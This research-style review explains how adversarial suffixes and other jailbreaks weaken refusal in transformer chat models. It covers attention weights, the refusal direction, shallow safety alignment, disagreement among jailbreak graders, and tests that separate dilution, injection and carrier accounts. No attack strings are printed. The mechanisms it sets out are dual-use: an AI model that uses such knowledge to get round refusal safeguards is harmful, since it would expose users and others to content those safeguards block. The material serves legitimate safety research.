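# Attention and token-level jailbreaks: how added or altered tokens weaken refusal in transformers, and how good the evidence is

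## How a transformer reads a prompt and comes to refuse it

Large language models are programs that continue a text, one small piece at a time. Companies that turn them into chat assistants train them further to help with most requests and refuse some, such as requests for help with violence or fraud. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. Some jailbreaks are long pieces of role-play. Others leave the request unchanged and add a short string that looks like gibberish.

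One popular explanation for why added gibberish can weaken refusal is that it draws attention away from the harmful request, or away from the computation that produces a refusal. Attention is the mechanism by which a transformer, the network design behind most current chat models, carries information from one part of a text to another. Judging this explanation requires knowing some details of how a transformer works, where in the model a refusal comes from, and how researchers decide that a jailbreak has succeeded.

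### From a typed request to the first word of the reply

Suppose a user asks a chat model to help spread a false rumour about a neighbour. Before the model receives the request, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens. These may be whole words, punctuation marks or, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, pieces of words. Each token has a fixed entry in the model's vocabulary, and each entry has its own vector, a long list of numbers, so *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) writes a prompt as a matrix with one row per token.

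Chat software wraps the user's text in a template before the model reads it. The model receives, in order, some tokens that open the user's turn, the request, the adversarial suffix if an attacker has added one, and a few fixed tokens, called the chat template tokens, that mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's reply. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) divides the prompt in this way.

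Each token's vector now passes through a stack of layers, dozens of them in a large model. The vector at a given position, as it stands at any point on the way up, is the residual stream at that position. Every layer changes it by addition, in two steps. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the steps like this, leaving out normalisation and the encoding of word order:

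$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

Here $x_i^{(l)}$ is the residual stream at position $i$ on entering layer $l$. The attention step takes in the vectors at positions 1 to $i$, while the MLP step (multilayer perceptron, a small network that transforms one vector at a time) takes in only the vector at position $i$. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself, where what one layer adds stays for later layers to use unless some layer cancels it.

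After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again for the next one. So the first word of the reply, whether "I" (as in "I cannot") or "Sure", comes from a single vector, the one at the last chat template token. That vector must contain any information from the request that the model uses to choose the first word, since the request ends several positions earlier.

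### What an attention head does

The attention step is where that transfer happens. Each attention layer contains a number of attention heads working in parallel, and each head adds its own output to the residual stream. A head computes three things from the vector at each position: a query, a key and a value. To work out what position $i$ receives, it compares the query at $i$ with the key at every position $j$ up to $i$, and turns the resulting scores into attention weights:

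$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\!\big(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}\big)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp\!\big(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k}\big)}$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector, stops the scores from growing with that number. The rest of the formula, the softmax function, turns the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to 1. If three positions have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

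The head's output at position $i$ is then a weighted sum:

$$\mathrm{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ turn the source token's vector into what the head writes. One term of this sum, the attention weight times the transformed vector, is the value contribution of token $j$. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two parts are separable. Queries and keys determine where a head reads from, while values and the output matrix determine what it copies. A head can therefore copy almost nothing of consequence from a token with a large weight, or copy something that changes the whole reply from a token with a modest weight. A map of attention weights shows only where the head reads from.

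The sums above stop at $i$, so each position uses information only from itself and earlier positions. This restriction is called causal masking. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the matrix form as $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{d_k} + M)\,V$, where adding the mask $M$ applies the restriction. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, set the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights exactly zero.

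A suffix comes after the request, so it cannot change the vectors the model computes at the request's tokens in any layer. It can only affect the computation at its own positions and at later ones, which hold the chat template tokens and the reply.

### Where refusal comes from

A model trained only to predict the next token in very large amounts of text has no particular habit of refusing, so developers add one with further training. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* lists the usual methods: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good example replies; reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which it learns to produce replies that score well on a measure of human preferences; and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it on pairs of better and worse replies. These methods adjust the weights of the existing layers and heads, without adding a separate "refusal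 module", until harmful requests tend to lead to replies that begin with an apology.

The last few token positions before the reply probably have a large influence on whether a model refuses. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave three open chat models harmful requests with and without the chat template tokens. Llama-3-8B refused 96.0% of the requests with the tokens and 58.9% without them. The drop was smaller for Qwen2-7B (98.0% to 81.3%) and Llama-2-7B (100% to 85.3%). Most refusals survived in all three models, and some of the drop may have occurred because the models rarely saw prompts without a template in training. Still, Zhao and colleagues found a matching pattern in the models' internal vectors for harmful requests that the models had accepted and harmless ones that they had refused. At the last token of the request, the vectors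 grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, but at the last chat template token they grouped by whether the model went on to refuse.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) provides similar evidence from the model's replies. When the researchers inserted the tokens that open an assistant's turn into the middle of a reply, the vectors at those tokens separated harmful from harmless material far more clearly than the vectors at the latest ordinary word.

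Arditi and colleagues gave this internal signal a definition that most later studies use. They ran a model on harmful and on harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at the chat template tokens. For each layer $l$ and each such position $i$ they then subtracted the average for the harmless instructions from the average for the harmful ones:

$$r_i^{(l)} = \mu_i^{(l)}(\text{harmful}) - \mu_i^{(l)}(\text{harmless})$$

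From these candidates they kept the one vector with the strongest effect on refusal and the least effect on anything else, called the refusal direction. In 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, they found that its presence in the residual stream makes refusal likely and that removing it largely prevents refusal. Treating refusal as a single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and found them geometrically distinct. The directions for refusals on safety grounds were closer to one another than to those for refusals for lack of ability. *Minionese* (2026), in its review of the field, cites work that finds whole families of directions that can produce refusal. A single direction is still a useful measure of how strongly a model is tending towards refusal, and jailbreak studies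 mostly use it that way.

### The first few tokens of the reply

Refusals tend to open with the same few words. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful instructions, and in 96.1% of cases the reply opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Gemma-7B opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. Qi and colleagues argue that refusal depends mostly on these opening words.

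They first tested models that had no safety training. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When they began its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let it continue, the figure fell to 2.1%. For the base version of Gemma-7B, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Ordinary text contains many apologies, and text that apologises for not doing something seldom goes on to do it. A base model can therefore already continue a refusal once it has begun, so safety training may only need to teach it to produce the opening words.

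Qi and colleagues then checked whether training had in fact taken this shortcut. They fed harmful answers, token by token, to a safety-trained model and to its base version and measured how far the two models' predictions diverged at each position. The divergence was large over the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. They call this shallow safety alignment. The arithmetic behind it is simple. The probability that a model gives a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ is a product:

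$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Training can push the product to nearly zero by making the first token, $h_1$, very unlikely while leaving the second factor close to 1. The usual training methods do little to discourage this. People who write example replies do not write ones that begin to help with a crime and then stop and refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with an apology almost never produces a harmful opening, so training almost never penalizes it for how it would have continued.

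Once a model gets past the opening of a reply without refusing, it often goes on to comply. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to produce harmful content in 42.1% of cases. With forty tokens, the rate was 57.0%. They then trained the model further on examples in which a reply starts out harmful and turns into a refusal, and the two rates fell to 2.8% and 4.5%. This is the strongest evidence for their diagnosis, because they changed the supposed cause and the effect changed too. The same training also cut the success rate of adversarial suffixes on one standard set of requests from 65.6% to 19.0%. Suffixes still worked on roughly one request in five, so training a model to refuse partway through a reply does not fully protect against them.

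These models date from 2023 and 2024, and training methods have changed since. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a version that orders the training examples in stages. The staged version suppressed unsafe content 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO between the 20th and the 100th token of a reply, averaged over the models in the study. So shallowness is a common product of training, and developers can reduce it.

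The finding considerably narrows where to look for a suffix's effect on attention. If a refusal depends on the first few tokens of the reply, and the model computes the first of those at the last chat template token, then the suffix needs to change what happens at only a few positions directly after the suffix.

### Adversarial suffixes, and what counts as success

An adversarial suffix is a sequence of tokens, usually unreadable, that an attacker adds to the end of a request to prevent refusal. The attacker finds it with an automated search. Most research on attention and jailbreaks examines suffixes found by one search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG when most working jailbreaks were written by hand. GCG searches for tokens that make the model likely to give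 an affirmative reply. Some suffixes it found on small open models also worked on the public versions of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude.

The usual measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests it gets the model to comply with. A grader decides whether each reply counts as compliance. The simplest grader looks for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts every reply without one as a success. Other graders are models, either classifiers trained to recognise harmful replies or general language models given written instructions for judging.

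These graders can disagree wildly about the same attack. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three open models with 50 harmful requests and scored the results in three ways. For GCG they obtained these success rates:

| Model | No refusal phrase in the reply | Trained classifier | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 34% | 4% | 18% |
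| Vicuna-7B | 90% | 36% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74% | 24% | 28% |

When Vicuna was given plain requests with no jailbreak, the phrase grader counted 30% as successes and the language model counted 24%. Compared with these baselines, GCG tripled Vicuna's compliance rate by one measure and raised it by ten percentage points by the other. No grader was consistently the strictest. For a different attack, built on nested fictional scenes, the classifier found no successes, while the language model found a success rate of 37.3%. Nguyen and colleagues point out that disagreement alone does not show which grader is wrong. Finding out would require independent labels for the individual replies.

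Some grading errors are obvious without labels. Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026), in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, describe a model that was asked for an advertisement urging children to do something dangerous and wrote a warning to parents instead. The warning contained no stock refusal phrase, so a phrase grader would score it as a successful jailbreak. A phrase grader can also mistake a successful jailbreak for a refusal, because a reply can apologise and then comply, as *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) notes of its own phrase grader. Language-model graders can be unreliable too. When Davis and colleagues kept the judging instructions fixed and changed only the judge model, the measured success rate of one descendant of GCG ranged from 6% to 88%.

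Interfering with a model's attention can damage the model so badly that it produces nonsense. Nonsense contains no apology, so a grader that only checks for refusal phrases will count it as a loss of refusal. Arditi and colleagues guarded against this by pairing a phrase count with a classifier for harmful content. Ben-Tov and colleagues used a trained classifier that grades replies from 0 to 1, counting 0.65 and above as success, 0.35 and below as failure, and the rest as borderline. Zhao and colleagues relied on phrases. Success rates from these studies cannot be compared directly because they measure different things.

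### Taking part and explaining

Only attention moves information between positions, and the first word of the reply depends on the vector at the last chat template token, so a suffix can influence that word only through attention. The same is true of every suffix, harmful or harmless, and of every other word in the prompt. We would therefore learn very little from an experiment that showed only that attention is involved in a jailbreak.

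It is still unclear whether attention explains why refusal fails or is only one step in the process. The model might attend less to the request, reducing the request's influence. The suffix might write something into the residual stream that overrides a refusal. Or attention might only carry the suffix's effect to another computation, perhaps in the MLP layers, that makes the decisive change. A shift in attention weights from the request to the suffix would be consistent with all three explanations.

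## What added or altered tokens can change in attention

Part of the answer follows from the transformer's design and doesn't depend on experiments. The design determines which of the model's internal vectors an added token can affect, and it gives an exact rule for how much attention the existing tokens lose to the new ones.

### Before the request, after it, or inside it

Causal masking prevents a suffix from changing the request's vectors. In the first layer, each request token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, whose vectors are the same with or without the suffix. The request's vectors therefore enter the second layer unchanged, and the same reasoning applies in every later layer.

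This means the keys and values available to later positions from the request are unchanged too. Zhao and colleagues found that the vector at the last token of a request mostly reflects whether the request is harmful. A suffix doesn't change that vector, so any information about harm that the model has computed by that point is still available to the chat template tokens. A suffix therefore cannot work by making the request look harmless at the request's own tokens.

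Some experiments also have a guaranteed result, whatever the added text is. If a researcher blocked all attention from later positions to the suffix, the model would reply as though the suffix were absent, apart from a gap in the position numbers. Ben-Tov and colleagues studied the less obvious question of which later positions matter by separately cutting the paths from the suffix to the template and to the reply.

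Text placed before the request can do more, because every request token can attend to it, so the request's own vectors can change from the first attention step onwards. For example, a model can represent the token "shoot" differently after a paragraph about photography than after one about hunting. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) offers a hint that placement matters in practice. It adapted models with learned vectors instead of words, and these worked better before the input than between the input and the output.

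*Attention Slipping* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2025) sorts jailbreaks by where they add text. GCG adds it only after the request. Many-shot jailbreaks, which fill the conversation with earlier exchanges, add it only before. Attacks that wrap the request in a scenario usually do both. The argument from causal masking applies only to text after the request, so it covers all the text GCG adds, none of the text many-shot jailbreaks add, and usually only part of the text in scenario attacks.

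Misspelling a word in the request, or writing it in unusual capitals, may make the tokenizer split it into different tokens with different vectors. The new tokens may receive more or less attention than the old ones. *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (2026), which studies reading comprehension rather than jailbreaks, reports both effects. One change of letter case raised attention on the altered word by 1.1 percentage points, while another reduced it in the late layers.

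| Change to the prompt | Request's tokens | Request's vectors in higher layers | Template's vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix | Same | Same | Can change |
| Prefix | Same | Can change | Can change |
| Altered spelling | Different | Can change | Can change |

### How new tokens take attention from old ones

The attention weights at any one position sum to 1, so new tokens can only gain attention if the existing ones lose it. Let $s_j$ be the score of an existing token $j$ in some head, and let $Z$ be the sum of $e^{s_j}$ over all the existing tokens. If the new tokens add a further $Z'$ to that sum, the weight of token $j$ changes from $a_j$ to $a'_j$:

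$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{Z}, \qquad a'_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{Z+Z'} = a_j \cdot \frac{Z}{Z+Z'}$$

Every existing weight shrinks by the same factor, so the ratio between any two stays the same. The meaning of the new tokens matters here only through its effect on their scores.

The rule assumes that the scores of the existing tokens do not change. For the template tokens, this is nearly true in the first layer, though not exactly true in models that encode the distance between tokens, because a suffix pushes the template further from the request. In higher layers, the scores can also change because the template's queries may already contain information from the suffix.

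Suppose a head at the last template token has exponentiated scores that add up to 6 for the request and 2 for the template. The request's weight is 6/8, or 0.75. Adding a suffix whose exponentiated scores add up to 12 raises the total from 8 to 20, so the request's weight falls to 6/20, or 0.30. The template's weight falls from 0.25 to 0.10, and the suffix gets the remaining 0.60. The request still receives three times as much attention as the template.

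The effect on refusal depends on the values. Say that the request's values add +2 along the refusal direction and the template's add 0. Without a suffix, the head writes 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 along that direction. With the suffix, the result depends on what the suffix's own values contribute:

| Suffix's value along the refusal direction | Contribution of the request | Contribution of the suffix | Head's output |
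|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 1.5 | none | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| −1 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| +1.5 | 0.6 | +0.9 | 1.5 |

The attention weights are identical in the last three rows, but the head's output ranges from zero to its full original strength. In the bottom row, the request receives 60% less attention, but the refusal signal is unchanged because the suffix happens to make up the difference. In general, the new output is a blend of the old output and the suffix's average value, here 0.4 of the former and 0.6 of the latter. *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021) describes learned prefixes in much the same way, with a gating variable that sets the proportions.

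Since $Z'$ is a sum over all the new tokens, adding more tokens can draw more attention away from the request, even if each scores low. Sixty tokens with an exponentiated score of 0.2 each take as much attention as one token with a score of 12. Hu and colleagues measured this loss with what they call the attention rate, the request's share of attention with the added text divided by its share without it. In the example, the rate is 0.30/0.75 = 0.4. They ran GCG with 60-token suffixes, and in Gemma2-9B the median rate over all heads and layers was already about 0.8 at the start of the search. The unoptimised suffix had therefore taken roughly a fifth of the request's attention in a typical head.

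A very large amount of added text can make the request almost irrelevant to a transformer's answer. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that when a prompt of ordinary tokens placed before a query is much longer than the task, a transformer will with high probability give the same answer to every query with the same length and last token. The proof concerns extreme lengths, far beyond a suffix of a few dozen tokens.

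Many heads also have an attention sink, which limits this dilution. A sink is a token, often the first in the prompt, that receives a very large share of attention from later tokens, often regardless of its meaning. If the example head also had a sink with an exponentiated score of 72, the original total would be 80 and the request's weight would be 0.075. Adding the same suffix would reduce that weight to 6/92, or about 0.065. The request would lose 13% of its attention instead of 60%, because most of the attention on the suffix would come from the sink's share. The same suffix can therefore dilute the request heavily in one head and hardly at all in another.

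### Three claims and what they predict

The dilution claim is that a jailbreak works because the request receives less attention. In the worked example, this is the fall from 1.5 to 0.6. Hu and colleagues state the claim most plainly, writing that the model gradually gives less attention to the unsafe request during an attack, "ultimately causing a jailbreak".

The injection claim is that a jailbreak works because of what the attended adversarial tokens add to the residual stream. In the example, injection accounts for the further fall from 0.6 to 0, which happens only if the suffix's value vectors point away from refusal.

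The carrier claim is that attention only transports the effect, and that the decisive change happens in other computation. Suppose the suffix's values are 0 along the refusal direction but 3 along some unrelated direction. With a weight of 0.60, the head delivers 1.8 units of this unrelated signal to the template. The head writes nothing against refusal, but an MLP in a later layer might respond to the signal by cancelling the refusal. The carrier claim differs from injection because the refusal signal falls in a component that reads the attention step's output, rather than in the attention step itself.

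How much each of these matters depends on how strong the signal must be for the model to refuse. If the head in the example had to write at least 1 to trigger a refusal, dilution alone would prevent the refusal, but if 0.5 were enough, the model would still refuse and the suffix would have to do more than dilute attention. All three claims could also be true of the same jailbreak, each for a different set of heads.

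These claims imply different results when researchers intervene on a successful suffix. The table lists the results to expect from each claim if it were the whole explanation.

| Intervention | Dilution | Injection | Carrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the suffix with neutral filler that draws the same attention | Jailbreak still works | Refusal returns | Refusal returns |
| Block attention from the template to the suffix | Refusal returns | Refusal returns | Refusal returns |
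| Keep the attention weights but give the suffix neutral values | Jailbreak still works | Refusal returns | Refusal returns |
| Keep the weights and remove only what the suffix's values add along the refusal direction | Jailbreak still works | Refusal returns | Jailbreak still works |

Adding filler text takes the least effort of these tests, but it is easy to get wrong. Ben-Tov and colleagues compared GCG suffixes with several other kinds, including random words and "pointless" text such as a historical fact. Filler's failure to produce a jailbreak is evidence against dilution only if the filler took about as much attention from the request as the GCG suffix did. The filler may also contribute to the refusal direction itself. If its values were +1 along that direction, the head in the example would still write 1.2, and the experiment would make dilution look weaker than it is.

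Blocking a path in the usual way can't separate the claims, because it undoes the dilution and the injection at the same time. Ben-Tov and colleagues set the blocked scores to minus infinity before the softmax, so the remaining weights grow back to sum to 1. In the example, the request's weight returns to 0.75 and the output to 1.5. A researcher could instead keep all the weights unchanged and delete only the suffix's value contribution. The request's weight would stay at 0.30 and the output would be 0.6. Comparing the two cuts would show how much of the effect came from dilution, at least within that head.

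The only intervention in the table that distinguishes injection from carrying is removing just the part of the values that lies along the refusal direction. It assumes that this direction captures most of what matters for refusal, which is a simplification, as explained in the first section. A more direct test would hold the MLP outputs fixed at what they were in the run without the suffix and let only attention change. The jailbreak should still work in this test if the injection claim is right, but not if the carrier claim is.

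Researchers can also correct for dilution without intervening on the model. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) examines internal scores that rank harmful requests well but rank successful jailbreaks in the opposite order. Dilution could have caused this reversal, since wrapping a request in extra text reduced the total attention on the system prompt from 0.383 to 0.225. The extra text was added outside the system prompt, which always had the same 13 tokens, so dividing the score by the attention on those tokens should cancel a uniform loss. The ranking stayed reversed after this correction. Dilution therefore does not explain this reversal, and the study does not identify what does.

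Researchers can also split a head's output by source, because value contributions add up and those from the request and the attack can be totalled separately. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) does this for two groups of heads, one that jailbreaks suppress and one that stays active. The request's tokens contributed about equally to both groups, and the groups differed mainly in how they responded to the attack's tokens. This favours injection as the reason the two groups differ. It doesn't rule out dilution, because the request's contribution could have shrunk by a similar amount in both.

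### What a prefix cannot do within one layer

In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) used the competition rule to prove a limit on what prompts can do. They studied prefix-tuning, in which developers leave the model's weights unchanged and train a few vectors that sit before the input at every layer. These vectors need not correspond to real tokens. Any ordinary prompt placed before the input is equivalent to some prefix, so whatever is impossible for prefixes is also impossible for those prompts.

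Take a prefix of one vector, $s$, at position 0. The attention that position $i$ gives to a content token $j$ becomes

$$a'_{ij} = a_{ij}\,(1 - a'_{i0})$$

where $a'_{i0}$ is the attention that goes to the prefix. This is the same shrinking factor as before, written in terms of what the new token takes. Within one layer, then, a learned prefix cannot change the relative attention among content tokens. If a head attends more to one word of the request than to another, it will continue to do so whatever the prefix is.

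The head's output, $t_i$, changes in an equally restricted way:

$$t'_i = a'_{i0}\, W_V s + (1 - a'_{i0})\, t_i$$

The attention output moves part of the way towards $W_V s$, a vector that does not depend on the content. The content affects only how far the output moves. A longer prefix allows more directions, at most one per prefix vector.

To test how the limit affects behaviour, Petrov and colleagues trained a tiny transformer, with one layer and one head, to sort ten digits into ascending order. It sorted 91% of the sequences correctly. When they retrained all its weights to sort in descending order, it got 85% right, but when they trained a prefix for that task instead, it got 0%. The model had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and the prefix could not reverse that.

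They then trained a one-layer model with four heads on four tasks at once: sorting up, sorting down, adding one to each digit and adding two. Nothing in the input indicated which task to do, so the model performed one more or less at random. This time a prefix worked well, with accuracies between 90% and 98% depending on the task. The model already had heads suited to each task, so the prefix only had to push the output towards one of them.

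This second experiment matters more for jailbreaks because it shows that added vectors can completely change what a model does without changing the relative attention among the content tokens. In a chat model that can both refuse and comply, a suffix might select compliance in the same way. That would be injection, and attention might also act as a carrier if a later MLP makes the choice. The suffix would still take some attention from the request, but a researcher who looked only at that loss would miss the cause of the compliance.

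### What changes over several layers

The limit does not survive stacking. The first layer's outputs become the second layer's inputs, so a prefix that shifts those outputs also shifts the queries and keys that the second layer computes from them. Petrov and colleagues work this out for two attention layers with nothing in between. Let $\alpha_i$ be the attention that position $i$ gave to the prefix in the first layer, $\mu$ the vector that the prefix contributed, and $H$ the matrix that turns two vectors into a score. Up to a constant factor, the second layer's score between positions $i$ and $j$ is

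$$\alpha_i\alpha_j\,\mu^\top H\mu + \alpha_j(1-\alpha_i)\,t_i^\top H\mu + \alpha_i(1-\alpha_j)\,\mu^\top H t_j + (1-\alpha_i)(1-\alpha_j)\,t_i^\top H t_j$$

Without the prefix, the score contains only $t_i^\top H t_j$. One of the terms the prefix adds, $\mu^\top H t_j$, can be large for one content token and small for another, which can change their order. Suppose two content tokens have scores of 2 and 0 without the prefix, and so weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If every position then gives half its attention to the prefix, the original scores shrink to a quarter, 0.5 and 0. If $\mu^\top H t_j$ is 0 for the first token and 4 for the second, the second gains a quarter of 4, which is 1. The other two terms are the same for both tokens and cancel. The scores are now 0.5 and 1, and the weights are 0.38 and 0.62, so the second token gets more attention than the first.

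For a suffix, the formula becomes simpler. Request tokens cannot attend to the suffix, so $\alpha_j$ is zero for all of them, and the score that a template token gives to a request token is

$$\alpha_i\,\mu^\top H t_j + (1-\alpha_i)\,t_i^\top H t_j$$

A suffix leaves the request's keys unchanged but alters the template's query from the second layer onwards. This can shift the template's attention within the request, for instance from the word that makes it harmful to the harmless words around it. If the altered query favours some other token, the template can also attend less to the request as a whole without the suffix drawing a large share of attention in that layer. An overall fall in attention to the request in a high layer therefore need not come from simple competition with the suffix.

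Real suffixes can also have effects that depend on the request, which the theorem does not cover. Petrov and colleagues point out that their results hold for learned vectors placed after the input, since those are fixed at every layer, but not necessarily for ordinary tokens placed there. Suffix tokens attend to the request, so above the first layer their vectors depend on it, and what they pass on to the template can vary from request to request. The theorem's description of a push in a constant direction may therefore be wrong for the kind of attack that most studies examine. The paper leaves open whether a suffix can do more than a prefix.

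Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, argue that the one-layer limit has little bearing on modern models with dozens of layers. They compared attention in the last layer before and after prefix-tuning, ignoring the prefix and rescaling the other attention weights to sum to 1, and found that it had changed significantly. They looked at only one example from each of two datasets, so their result shows that such changes can happen in a deep model, as the two-layer calculation predicts, but not how common they are.

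They argue that prefix-tuning does poorly on large models because the prefix and the input compete for attention. A prefix that is long relative to the input takes too much attention from it, while a short one has little effect on a long input. An attacker who adds tokens to a request faces a version of the same trade-off, since the tokens have to weaken the influence of the reasons to refuse but still let the model answer the request. Pure dilution would weaken the influence of both the reasons to refuse and the request. A jailbreak that gets detailed and relevant answers must leave enough information about the request intact. This counts against the simplest form of the dilution claim, although different attention heads could carry information about the topic and the harm.

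Fixed relative attention also puts little limit on what a prefix could achieve in principle. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), a survey, describes a later proof that a suitable transformer with one attention head per layer can approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences, given the right prefix. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, show that even a single attention layer with random weights can approximate a wide class of smooth functions. Both results depend on choosing the prompt vectors freely. For prompts made of real tokens, Yu and colleagues prove that some sets of tasks are out of reach for any fixed transformer if prompt length is polynomially bounded. None of these proofs shows what a short search over real tokens can do to a trained chat model.

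Petrov and colleagues argue that if prompts mostly bring out abilities a model already has, then the success of adversarial prompts indicates that safety training masks unwanted abilities without removing them. Their experiments used small models and simple tasks, and they acknowledge that the limits they describe may not apply in the same way to large models. But their conclusion fits what Qi and colleagues found in real chat models, which could often continue a harmful answer once someone had supplied its first few tokens.

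## Measurements of where attention goes during a jailbreak

If the dilution claim is right, the harmful request should get less attention in a successful jailbreak than on its own. Hu and colleagues tested this in four open chat models and found a large fall in all of them, which they call attention slipping. This is the main observational evidence for dilution. It is good evidence that attention to the request falls, but much weaker evidence that the fall causes the model to comply.

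### The attention rate

Hu and colleagues compute the attention rate from the previous section separately for each head $h$ in each layer $l$. They use the attention weights at the last token of the prompt, just before the model produces the first word of its reply:

$$\mathrm{AR}^{(l,h)} = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{request}} a^{(l,h)}_{nj} \;\;\text{with the jailbreak text}}{\sum_{j \in \text{request}} a^{(l,h)}_{nj} \;\;\text{without it}}$$

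Here $n$ is the position of the last token.

The researchers ran GCG on Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, using 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection of such requests. In Gemma-2-9B, the median rate over all heads and layers fell from about 0.8 at the start of the search to about 0.3 at the end. It also dropped significantly in the other three models.

The suffix had 60 tokens throughout, so the fall from 0.8 to 0.3 must have come from a change in the tokens themselves. If the scores of the existing tokens stayed the same, the competition rule from the previous section gives a rate of $Z/(Z+Z')$. Then $Z'/Z$ equals $1/\mathrm{AR} - 1$, which rises from 0.25 to about 2.3, so the suffix would have competed for attention roughly nine times as strongly in a typical head.

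The other possibility is that the suffix changed the last token's query, so that the request itself scored lower. The attention rate alone can't distinguish these two cases, but also measuring attention to the tokens that open the user's turn could. Those tokens come before the request, and the suffix can't change their vectors either. If the suffix only competed for attention, their share would shrink by the same factor as the request's. If the request's share shrank more, the query must have changed. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) used a similar ratio between two parts of the same prompt to show that attention to a harmful request can fall relative to harmless text beside it as a model's reasoning gets longer.

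### Running a jailbreak backwards

GCG changes a suffix step by step, so researchers can measure attention at any point between failure and success. Many other methods have no such clear sequence, so Hu and colleagues started from finished jailbreaks and replaced randomly chosen parts of the jailbreak text with the placeholder "x", leaving the request unchanged. They measured the attention rate and the success rate with 100%, 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 0% of the text masked, using a trained classifier to judge the replies.

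They did this for GCG and two other kinds of jailbreak. AutoDAN uses an automated search to write readable text around the request. Their many-shot prompts put eight invented exchanges before the request, in which an assistant answers harmful questions. In all three, as more of the original text remained, the success rate rose and attention to the request fell.

This broadens the finding considerably, since it no longer depends on gibberish or on one search method. Replacing the missing tokens with placeholders also keeps the amount of text roughly constant. But masking a token removes both the attention it attracts and whatever it writes into the residual stream, so the injection claim predicts the same two curves. Many-shot prompts add a further complication, because text placed before the request can also change the request's own keys and values.

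A run of identical placeholders is also unusual input for a model, and it may receive less attention than ordinary prose. Replacing the masked tokens with unrelated but fluent text would show whether the attention rate still falls only when the jailbreak works.

### Large falls without success

A suffix can greatly reduce attention to the request and still fail to jailbreak the model. In Gemma-2-9B, even the unoptimised suffixes reduced it somewhat, though perhaps too little to matter. The final suffixes are stronger evidence against the dilution claim.

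In a later experiment with nearly the same set-up, Hu and colleagues found that GCG succeeded on 63% of requests with Qwen2.5-7B but only 11% with Llama-3.1-8B. They also describe Gemma-2-9B as resistant to GCG. Yet attention to the request dropped in all four models, and Gemma-2-9B was the model whose median fell to about 0.3. So a typical head can lose most of its attention to the request in a model that usually still refuses.

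Models may differ in how much signal they need to refuse. Llama-3.1-8B might need only a third of what Qwen2.5-7B requires, so comparisons between models can't settle whether dilution causes the jailbreaks. A better test would compare requests within one model, such as the roughly 11 on which GCG succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B and the 89 or so on which it failed. If dilution causes the jailbreaks, the successes should have clearly lower attention rates, even though all the suffixes have the same length and went through the same search. Ben-Tov and colleagues built 300 pairs of this kind for a different experiment, each with a failed and a successful attack on the same request.

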